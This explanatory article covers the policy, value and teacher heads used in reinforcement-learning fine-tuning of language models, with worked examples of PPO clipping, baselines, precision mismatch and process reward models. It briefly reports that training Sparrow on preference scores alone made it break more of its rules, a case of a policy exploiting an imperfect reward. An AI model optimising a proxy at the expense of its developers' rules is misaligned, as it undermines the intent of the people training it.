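# Policy, value and teacher heads in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

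## Background: a language model as an agent that is rewarded for its text

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model generates responses to prompts, a separate procedure gives each response a numerical score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Training uses up to three outputs. The policy head gives the probability of each possible next piece of text, and is the only one needed to use the finished model. The value head predicts the reward from an incomplete response. The teacher head supplies the model's probabilities from before this stage, so that the training algorithm can measure how far the model has drifted and penalise the drift. Training always requires the policy head, but whether the other two are useful enough to justify the extra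 memory and computation depends on the task, and practice has changed more than once.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every candidate a probability. In the book's example, the word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is appended, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The model actually predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens.

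Most current models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. A token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector of the same length from the old one and from the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector after any layer is called a hidden state, and after the last layer it carries information about the whole text up to that token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, hidden states of 16,384 numbers, and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

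Information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens. A single pass over a finished response therefore gives the hidden state for every unfinished version of it, and a network that takes hidden states as input can compute its output for every token at once.

### Heads and trunk

A head is the part of a network that turns a hidden state, the network's internal representation of a text, into one kind of output, such as a probability or a score. The layers below it are called the trunk, and several heads may share them. In the 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin use "head" in much the same way, for circuitry that engineers add on top of the basic transformer to fit it to a task. The "attention heads" inside each layer are unrelated.

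Heads vary widely in size. A head may be a single linear layer, as in the usual reward model, where one set of weights reduces the final hidden state to one number. It may also be a stack of top layers. For the dialogue agent Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained the top 16 of 80 layers separately for each job and shared the other 64. People also loosely use "value head" or "teacher head" for a whole separate model that shares nothing with the policy. The output has the same purpose in all these cases, but the designs differ in memory use and in the extent to which training one output disturbs another.

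### The model from which reinforcement learning starts

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on a very large body of text so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In a chapter on what comes after pretraining, Jurafsky and Martin warn that a model trained only to predict the next word has limits. It may add more text to an instruction when the user wanted the instruction carried out.

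Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often many thousands of them, and continue training on those. The objective, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give it, is to maximise the following sum, averaged over all the collected pairs of prompt and response:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\cdots+\log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{n-1}).$$

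Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the paired response. Each term is the log-probability of one response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same sum over all the tokens of a text. A response token with probability 0.9 contributes −0.1 to the sum and one with probability 0.1 contributes −2.3, so training acts mostly on the tokens to which the model gives low probability.

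For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on responses that human raters had preferred and on conversations in which the model had broken no rule. They report that the fine-tuned model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the pretrained model with a suitable prompt. One copy of the starting model then becomes the policy, which training continues to change, while another copy is kept fixed as the teacher.

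Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a given text token by token. Often developers have no such text and can only judge what the model produces, for example by running a test suite or asking a rater which of two answers is better. This judgment comes after the last token and does not identify which tokens were responsible for it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such late and sparse signals.

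### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In Yang and colleagues' survey, the state is the prompt together with the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Taking an action appends the token to the text to form the next state.

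This differs from a task such as steering a robot in two ways. First, the transition involves no chance, since appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so all the randomness lies in the policy. An exception is when a model calls a search engine, which brings in outside text. Glaese and colleagues handled this by treating the search query and the answer as separate episodes. Second, the agent decides when to stop, because the marker that ends a response is itself a token. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes a common failure in which the setup leaves the end marker out of the available actions and responses grow without bound.

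The reward is usually zero at every token except the last. The return from token $t$ is the total reward from there to the end of the response,

$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ could make later rewards count for less. For language models it is normally 1, because a response has a definite end and its quality belongs to the whole. With no discount and a single reward at the end, every token has the same return. A response of 500 tokens is then 500 decisions with one number to share among them, and that number alone cannot separate the decision that ruined a proof from the 499 that were harmless.

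Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations instead treat the entire response as one action, and considers both this and the token-by-token description valid. If the response is one action, the value head has only one state to evaluate, the prompt, and the average reward of several responses to that prompt can replace its estimate. In the token-by-token description, the value head can also evaluate intermediate states, predicting whether a half-written answer is likely to earn a high reward.

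Older reinforcement-learning terms are also still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the language model the "actor" and the value head the "critic". A value head that is a separate network is usually called a critic or value model.

### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a network that learns from human or AI judgements to score a finished response. The raw material is comparisons, since raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to grade one. Lambert gives the usual form, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If the network gives the chosen response $y_c$ the score $r(y_c)$ and the rejected response $y_r$ the score $r(y_r)$, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is

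$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_c)-r(y_r))}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the choices raters made.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave all predictions unchanged. A score of 3 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing what score to expect. This is one reason training algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, before using the score.

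The human judgements used to train a reward model are noisy. Sparrow's raters agreed with one another 67% of the time when picking the best of three responses. The policy also learns what the reward model measures, which may not capture everything the developers wanted. Glaese and colleagues found that training on preference scores alone made Sparrow's responses much more popular with raters but also made it break more of its rules. Adding a second reward model, which estimated whether Sparrow had violated a given rule, reduced the violations.

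Verifiable rewards come from a program instead of a learned model. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs generated code against its tests, and returns 1 or 0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this approach popular. Verifiable rewards suit tasks with a checkable outcome, but are little use for tasks such as writing a condolence letter. A second language model can instead grade the response directly. This allows more tasks to be scored automatically, but the judge can make mistakes, as a learned reward model can.

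A reward model is easily confused with a value head because both may consist of a small layer that outputs one number. The standard reward model scores a finished response and is fully trained before reinforcement learning starts. A value head predicts, at every token, the future reward under the current policy, so it has to keep learning as that policy changes. Some reward models also give scores partway through a response. Outcome reward models estimate at each token whether the final answer will be right, and process reward models grade each step of the reasoning, but both learn from labelled responses collected beforehand.

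### One training step

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 3?" and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A method that uses all three heads runs a step in this order.

1. The policy samples a response, one token at a time: "17 × 3 = 51". In practice it does this for a whole batch of prompts.
2. The verifier checks the answer and returns a reward of 1. On a task without a checkable answer, a reward model would supply the score.
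3. The value head makes its predictions. Before the first token it might give 0.6, which amounts to a forecast that the policy gets this question right six times in ten.
4. The teacher processes the same text. It generates nothing of its own; it gives the probability that the initial model would have assigned to each token the policy chose. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities feeds a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
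5. The algorithm computes advantages. An advantage is how much better a token or response turned out than expected. Leaving the penalty aside, and looking only at the forecast before the first token, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A wrong answer would have given 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.
6. The algorithm updates the parameters. The policy changes so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so, and the value head moves its forecast towards the return that actually occurred.

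Lambert compresses the policy's part of the last step into one line:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The size of the advantage $A_t$ scales the step, and its sign determines whether the step makes the action more or less probable. The next step uses new samples from the updated policy.

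The fourth item requires the policy and teacher to split text into tokens identically and treat special markers the same way, which is easy to get wrong. Otherwise, Roitman warns, the comparison between them is invalid, and the penalty responds to differences in tokenization or marker handling.

| Part | Output | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy head | a probability for each possible next token | trained |
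| Value head | expected return, at each token | trained |
| Teacher head | the initial model's probabilities for the same tokens | frozen |
| Reward model | a score for the finished response | frozen |
| Verifier | pass or fail | a program, with nothing to train |

Developers may train the trunk along with the policy or freeze it, as DeepMind did with Sparrow's. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm used in much early work with human feedback, normally has a value head, while GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces it with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Many recent training runs for reasoning models switch the penalty off, so they don't need a teacher.

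Glaese and colleagues' description of Sparrow uses the names policy, value and teacher together, and "teacher", "reference model" and "initial policy" usually mean the same frozen network. "Teacher" has since gained a second common meaning, a model that the student should come to resemble, often a stronger one. In on-policy distillation, the subject of *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), this teacher evaluates the tokens that the student has sampled. The mathematics is almost the same for both kinds of teacher. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives its method from the standard objective for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and replaces the reference model with a teacher of the second kind. The KL term can keep a policy close to its starting point or move it toward a different model, depending on which network supplies the probabilities.

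## The policy head: from hidden state to next-token probabilities

The policy head, usually called the language-model head or LM head, turns the trunk's final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In nearly all language models, it is a single matrix followed by a fixed formula. Reinforcement learning adds nothing to this head and continues training the pretrained weights with a different loss.

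### Scores, softmax and temperature

Let $h$ be the final hidden state, a vector of $D$ numbers, and let the vocabulary contain $V$ tokens. The head is a matrix $W$ with $V$ rows and $D$ columns, which gives every token a score, or logit:

$$z=Wh.$$

The score of token $i$ is the dot product of row $i$ with the hidden state. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^{z_j/T}}.$$

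$T$ is the temperature, which is 1 unless developers choose otherwise. Godey and Artzi (2026) trained 2-billion-parameter models for *Lost in Backpropagation* with $D = 4{,}096$ and $V = 49{,}152$, so the matrix in the full-size head had about 200 million parameters.

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 would give the same result. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps and sharpens the distribution to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, while a temperature of 2 halves them and flattens it to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. If the sampler uses a temperature other than 1, the training software has to divide the scores by the same number, or it will update a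 different policy from the one that generated the text.

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, the same sum that supervised fine-tuning maximises. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. For example, a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $10^{-23}$ but a log-probability of −52.7.

### The gradient on the scores

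At temperature 1, the log-probability of a chosen token $a$ is its score minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Differentiating with respect to the score of token $j$ gives $1-p_j$ if $j$ is the chosen token and $-p_j$ otherwise. In vector form,

$$\nabla_z\log p_a=e_a-p,$$

where $e_a$ is the one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. For the second token in the example this is (0, 1, 0) − (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) = (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090).

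Pretraining uses this vector as it stands, and the chosen token is the one in the training text. In reinforcement learning the policy has sampled the token itself, and the algorithm multiplies the vector by the advantage. Lambert derives that multiplication from the goal of raising the expected reward. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its reward $R$. Because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the sum is itself an average over responses, which sampling can estimate:

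$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right].$$

The formula doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a test suite or a human rater. Replacing $R$ with an advantage, which a value head or a group average can supply, reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its expected value. This is because the softmax gradient $e_a-p$ averages to $p-p=0$ when tokens are sampled from $p$, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled token adds nothing on average.

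Suppose the policy samples the second token with an advantage of +1, and the algorithm takes a step of size 1 on the scores. The scores become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probabilities become 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087. The table compares this outcome with three others from the same starting point.

| Sampled token and advantage | New probabilities | New ÷ old probability of the sampled token |
|---|---|---|
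| Second, +1 | 0.362, 0.551, 0.087 | 2.25 |
| Second, −1 | 0.858, 0.076, 0.065 | 0.31 |
| First, +1 | 0.773, 0.159, 0.068 | 1.16 |
| Third, +1 | 0.452, 0.253, 0.295 | 3.28 |

A negative advantage shows only that the sampled token was a poor choice, not which token would have been better. In the second row, most of the freed probability goes to the token that was already most likely, and the third token's probability falls even though its score rose slightly. Rewarding a rare token changes its probability by a much larger factor than rewarding a common one, which matters for PPO below.

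### From the scores to the weights

The example changed the scores directly, but training can only change weights. If $g$ is the advantage times $e_a-p$, the head's update is proportional to $g h^\top$, and the trunk receives $W^\top g$, which has only $D$ numbers. Because $V$ is usually many times larger than $D$, most directions of $g$ cannot reach the trunk.

Suppose, for instance, that the hidden state is a single number, $h = 1$, and the three rows of $W$ are 1, 0 and −1, which gives the example's probabilities. If the policy samples the second token with advantage +1, the trunk receives a gradient of −0.665 + 0.090 = −0.575. Lowering $h$ by 0.575 flattens the distribution to 0.480, 0.314 and 0.205. The second token's probability rises, but the third's more than doubles, even though the policy did not sample it. A step on the three rows of $W$ instead gives 0.362, 0.551 and 0.087, as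 before.

Godey and Artzi argue that this compression is a serious flaw in how language models learn. In five model families, the part of the gradient that could not pass back through the head had 95–99% of the length of the whole gradient. The part that survived mostly had 10–30% of the full length. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because the two parts are at right angles. Godey and Artzi then pretrained eight models with the same trunk but with heads restricted to ranks from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest-rank head needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with the lowest-rank head reached after about 11 billion.

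In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) objects that a low-rank head also restricts the scores the model can produce, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the backward path. Murugan kept the full head and reduced only the rank of the gradient sent into the trunk. Halving that rank raised validation loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the head raised it by 0.180. In a smaller model, removing the supposedly lost component from the head's update raised the loss by 0.625, so ordinary training does use that component.

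The two studies also disagree about a synthetic language in which every text repeats one symbol. Godey and Artzi's models failed to learn the language when it had 131,072 symbols, although each symbol appeared about 300 times. Murugan points out that those appearances came from only about five independent texts per symbol.

Murugan's objection to the design is convincing, but Murugan's larger test model had only 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Godey and Artzi's. It is still unclear how much the backward path matters at scale. Both studies also concern pretraining. The compression occurs in reinforcement learning too, because a gradient of the same form passes through the same matrix, but neither study measured whether it slows learning from rewards. If developers freeze the head, Murugan's reply no longer applies, because the part of the gradient that doesn't reach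 the trunk then trains nothing.

### PPO's ratio and the old policy

Generating responses is slow, so training algorithms often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the current policy differs from the old policy, the one that produced the samples. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})}.$$

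If the current policy gives a token twice its old probability, the token would now appear twice as often, so it gets twice the weight. This reweighting is called importance sampling. The old policy doesn't need its own network, because the software can store the log-probability of each sampled token. Unlike the teacher, the old policy changes with every new batch.

The ratio can become very large, so PPO limits its effect by maximising

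$$\min\bigl(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the second token's ratio of 2.25 becomes 1.2, a constant with zero gradient, so the token has no further influence until the next batch. For a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, for example to 0.5 for a token with a positive advantage, the gradient remains and can move the ratio back toward the interval.

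Clipping does not restrain the first update, because every ratio is 1 at that point. The example overshoots in a single step. In practice, developers rely on small steps to prevent overshooting, and clipping stops later updates from pushing a token further.

As the table shows, a step that leaves a common token inside the limit at 1.16 can take a rare one to 3.28. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports this problem with words such as "Wait" and "However", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its reasoning. These words had low probabilities in the base model. After the first of the 16 updates MiniMax made on each batch, they tended to exceed the limit and stop contributing to the rest.

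MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the ratio but treats it as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient, so every token still contributes. In a test on competition mathematics, it matched DAPO, a GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, in half the training steps.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to long training runs to estimate the pass rate that each method would eventually approach. Starting from a basic recipe, CISPO had a much higher estimated ceiling than DAPO. Within their full recipe, the two losses had similar ceilings, but CISPO got there with less computation and was less sensitive to where developers set the clipping limit.

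### Where the sampled and trained distributions part

PPO's correction assumes that the tokens were sampled from the distribution that the stored probabilities describe. Truncated sampling breaks this assumption. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of $p$, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $p=0.8$, the sampler in the example keeps the first two tokens, with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, and never picks the third. The average of $e_a-p$ is then (0.066, 0.024, −0.090) instead of zero. Even if every token had the same positive advantage, training would steadily suppress the third token because the sampler never picks it.

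DeepMind used this kind of sampling when it trained Sparrow and left the mismatch uncorrected. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a simple fix. The software records which tokens the sampler excluded at each step and excludes them from the trained policy's softmax too, so both distributions cover the same tokens. DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with this mask helped keep the model's language consistent during training.

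A second mismatch arises even without truncation. Most systems generate text with an inference engine (software built for fast generation, such as vLLM) and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights but return slightly different probabilities. As *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains, the order of additions affects the result in computer arithmetic. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 8 significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and the inference engine may store some values at lower precision. A further cause, identified in *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), is that one program may round an intermediate result to BF16 where the other keeps it in 32 bits.

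Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show which tokens suffer most. Let $p$ be the training software's probability for a sampled token and $q$ the inference engine's, both from the same weights. If the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, differ by $\delta$, then

$$\frac{p}{q}=1+(1-p)(e^{\delta}-1).$$

A gap of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.49 for a token with probability 0.245, but only 1.006 for a token with probability 0.99. The same numerical disagreement therefore distorts the update far more for uncertain tokens.

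Multiplying each token's gradient by $p/q$ corrects its probability exactly, but a few extreme ratios can dominate the batch. This is mainly a problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny numerical difference can send the token to different experts and greatly change its probability. In Yu and colleagues' dense comparison model, where every token passes through the same weights, the gaps stayed close to zero. In a mixture-of-experts model, their bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as without it.

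One remedy is to make the training software reuse the experts that the inference engine chose. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), training of DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapsed at step 100 without this reuse and remained stable for all 250 steps with it. Another remedy is to cap the ratio and accept some bias. Yu and colleagues lower the cap as the token's probability rises, so that it takes effect at the same log-odds gap for nearly all tokens. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

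### Computing the head in 32-bit precision

The policy head can be a large source of numerical error. During MiniMax-M1's training, the two programs' token probabilities differed enough to stop the reward from growing. MiniMax checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the difference to unusually large values at the output layer. Computing the head in FP32, the 32-bit format, raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from a little over 0.9 to over 0.99, and the reward began to rise. MiniMax had not seen the problem in smaller dense models with standard attention.

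Khatri and colleagues also tested an FP32 head on a dense model with 8 billion parameters. With their basic recipe, it raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of their final recipe suggest an error margin of about 0.02, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. When they removed the FP32 head from the final recipe, the dense model did about as well, but Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, still benefited from having it. The benefit thus depends on the rest of the system, and a loss that caps extreme ratios seems to make the FP32 head less necessary. They keep it anyway to protect against instability.

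An FP32 head also can't remove differences that arise in the trunk. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared a small model's outputs in two 16-bit formats, always taking the most probable token. On 30 of 100 prompts, the outputs diverged because of a near-tie at the head, and recomputing the head in FP32 removed 22 of those divergences. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) changes the number format of the whole model. FP16 uses the same memory as BF16 and has 11 significant bits instead of 8, but it covers a narrower range of values. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller with FP16, whereas with BF16 it grew as responses got longer.

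The sampler and the trainer need to agree with each other, even if neither is especially precise. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026), which compares the same models on different makers' chips, warns that higher precision is not a safe way to match outputs computed in BF16. MiniMax and Khatri et al. both changed the head in the sampler and the trainer together.

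### Stale weights and how GLM-5 handles the mismatch

Many systems generate and train at the same time on separate processors, so that neither has to wait. The sampler then works with weights that are several updates old. Khatri and colleagues prefer to send new weights to the sampler even in the middle of a response, so its beginning and end may come from different policies. Training was most effective when the trainer could run up to eight updates ahead. This approach reached a similar performance ceiling to generating a full batch before each round of updates, with much less computation. A moderate delay therefore does little harm if the ratio corrects for it.

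*GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses different corrections for two stages of training. For reasoning tasks, it uses two ratios to separate numerical mismatch from changes due to learning. The first compares the probabilities that the training software and the inference engine give a token under the same old weights. If this ratio is between 0.5 and 2, it multiplies the token's gradient; otherwise, the token contributes nothing. The second compares the token's probabilities under the current and old policies, both computed in the training software. PPO's clipping applies to this second ratio, with limits of 0.8 and 1.28.

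That separation is impractical for long agent tasks, such as repairing software, because the weights may change several times during one attempt, and recomputing the old probabilities would require a stored copy of every version. GLM-5's developers therefore take each token's old probability from the log-probability that the inference engine recorded when it generated the token, and divide the current policy's probability by it. The ratio reflects both numerical error and changes in the weights since the token was generated. Tokens whose ratio falls outside a set interval contribute no gradient, whatever the sign of their advantage, and the system discards an attempt if its earliest weights are too old. The developers accept that this method introduces some bias, and report that training became more stable.

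The system also passes the sampled token IDs to the trainer. Given only the text, the trainer might tokenize it differently and assign probabilities and advantages to tokens that the policy never sampled.

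## The value head: what it predicts and how it assigns credit

The training algorithm uses the value head's predictions to compute advantages. In its simplest form, the value head is a linear layer that maps the trunk's hidden state $h$ to a single number, $w^\top h+b$.

### The value of an unfinished text

The value of a prefix is the average return that the current policy would earn if it finished the text many times from that point:

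$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t\mid s_t\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $G_t$ is the return from there to the end. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of how to train value heads, points out that if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and there is no discount, the value is the probability that the policy will answer correctly from $s_t$.

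Researchers can check a value head by letting the policy finish the same prefix many times and comparing the average reward with the prediction. *Start Classifying* used 256 completions per prefix, which keeps the standard error to about 0.03 or less. Doing this at every token of a 500-token response would take 128,000 completions, whereas a value head makes all 500 predictions in one pass.

The same prefix has different values under different policies. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, report that even GPT-5 predicted values poorly when it had too little information about the model that would finish the text. They therefore give their own value model a prompt stating the policy's size and recent average success rate. The value model in *$V_0$* (2026) takes as input a record of how the policy performed on earlier prompts. An ordinary value head gets no such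 description, so training has to encode the policy's current ability in its weights.

### The current policy and the best policy

The value head predicts the expected reward under the current policy. A better policy might achieve more, so the term "achievable reward", which people sometimes use for this prediction, is misleading.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 27 × 43?" and the policy has written "27 × 43 = 35² − 8² =". This is correct, since 27 is 35 − 8 and 43 is 35 + 8, and a policy that computes the squares correctly will finish with 1225 − 64 = 1161. But if the current policy often gets squares wrong and reaches the right answer from here only 20% of the time, the value of the prefix is 0.2. If the policy had a 60% chance of reaching the right answer before it chose this method, the choice lowered the value by 0.4, even though the mathematics is correct.

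The optimal value $V^*$ is instead the value under the best possible policy. It is 1 for this prefix and for almost any other, because a perfect policy could notice a mistake and start again if it had enough tokens left. $V^*$ therefore gives little information about which tokens help the current policy.

It would also make a poor baseline. With a baseline of 0.2, a success from this prefix has an advantage of 0.8 and a failure has −0.2. With a baseline of 1, a success has an advantage of 0 and a failure has −1, so the rare successes contribute nothing to the policy gradient. The expected gradient is the same in both cases, for reasons given below, but the average squared advantage is five times larger with a baseline of 1.

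A KL penalty makes the optimal value more informative, because it charges the best policy for moving away from the teacher. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, define the optimal value in this setting as the highest value that any policy can reach after paying the penalty. When the only reward comes at the end, it has a closed form, which *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) gives for a whole prompt:

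$$V^*(x)=\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the teacher and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The formula also works for a prefix if the teacher finishes the text. If the teacher succeeds 20% of the time, the optimal value is 0.30 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.84 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The value approaches 1 as the penalty weakens and 0.2 as it strengthens.

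Some algorithms estimate the optimal value, but they can't do so simply by averaging the policy's rewards. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a sampled response's final return estimates the value of continuing with the policy that produced it, and cannot in general replace the optimal value. PPO's value head learns from such returns, so it estimates the value of the current policy.

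### Reward models, process reward models and Q-functions

Several other networks also produce scores for text, and the unfinished multiplication shows how they differ.

| Quantity | Result for "27 × 43 = 35² − 8² =" | Source of its training targets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the current policy | 0.2 | returns of the current policy's own responses |
| Reward model | normally no score until the response is finished | comparisons between finished responses |
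| Process reward model | correct | labels for individual steps |
| Q-function | a separate expected return for each possible next token | returns after particular tokens |

An outcome reward model is the model most similar to a value head, and Lambert notes that the two can have the same architecture. Because an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, its best possible prediction at a prefix is the success rate of the policy that generated them. It is in effect the value function of an earlier policy and becomes out of date as training continues.

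Process reward models are harder to classify because researchers use the name in two ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines them as judging whether each step is correct, but notes that other papers use the term for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which is a value. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that the two should be kept separate. A correct step can have a low value if it leads to a calculation that the policy will probably get wrong, and a wrong step can have a high value if the policy usually catches the mistake.

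The confusion arises partly from how developers label the training data. Paying people to check every step is expensive, so many developers have a model finish the solution several times from each step and see whether it reaches the right answer. Under one common rule, a step counts as correct if any of eight completions succeeds. A wrong step from which the model recovers only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. *SCAN* (2025) also criticizes such labels because a network trained on them learns the completing model's potential to reach the right answer rather than whether the step was right.

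Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a benchmark that asks a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. A process reward model trained on 860,000 solutions labelled through completions had an average F1 score of 40.1 out of 100. Training on a language model's judgments of the same solutions raised the score to 46.5, and training on 264,000 human-labelled examples raised it to 56.5. But completion-based labels did better than human labels when the task was to pick the best of eight finished answers, with 65.9% accuracy against 64.9%. The difference is small, but it fits the distinction, since a forecast of success can help choose an answer without showing where a solution goes wrong.

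A Q-function estimates the expected return after a particular next token. In the example, treat "1225" as one token and suppose the policy writes it 20% of the time. If the policy then succeeds 90% of the time, the Q-value of "1225" is 0.9. If the other continuations have an average Q-value of 0.025, the value of the prefix is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2. The advantage is the difference between the two quantities,

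$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which is 0.7 for "1225" and −0.175 on average for the alternatives.

Most language-model training doesn't need a separate Q-function. Lambert notes that appending a token involves no chance, so the token's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of the text that includes it. The value head already computes the value of that text at the next position. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to prefer a value function, which is that it takes only the state as input and is therefore easier to learn than a function of the state and the action.

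Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, argue that a value model need not keep learning during training. They reason that in reinforcement learning from human preferences, no new judgements arrive once the preference data is complete, so developers may as well train a value model on that data and freeze it. Their method matched or beat existing ones on three chat benchmarks. But a frozen model can't follow changes in the policy. If the policy in the example learned to square numbers, the value of the prefix might rise from 0.2 to 0.9 without any new judgement. Their frozen model estimates Q-values and supplies the learning signal itself, so such errors can affect the direction of training as well as its noise.

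### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

A baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for all of the policy's parameters, not only for the softmax scores. If the baseline $b(s)$ depends only on the prefix, its average contribution is

$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)
=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)
=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

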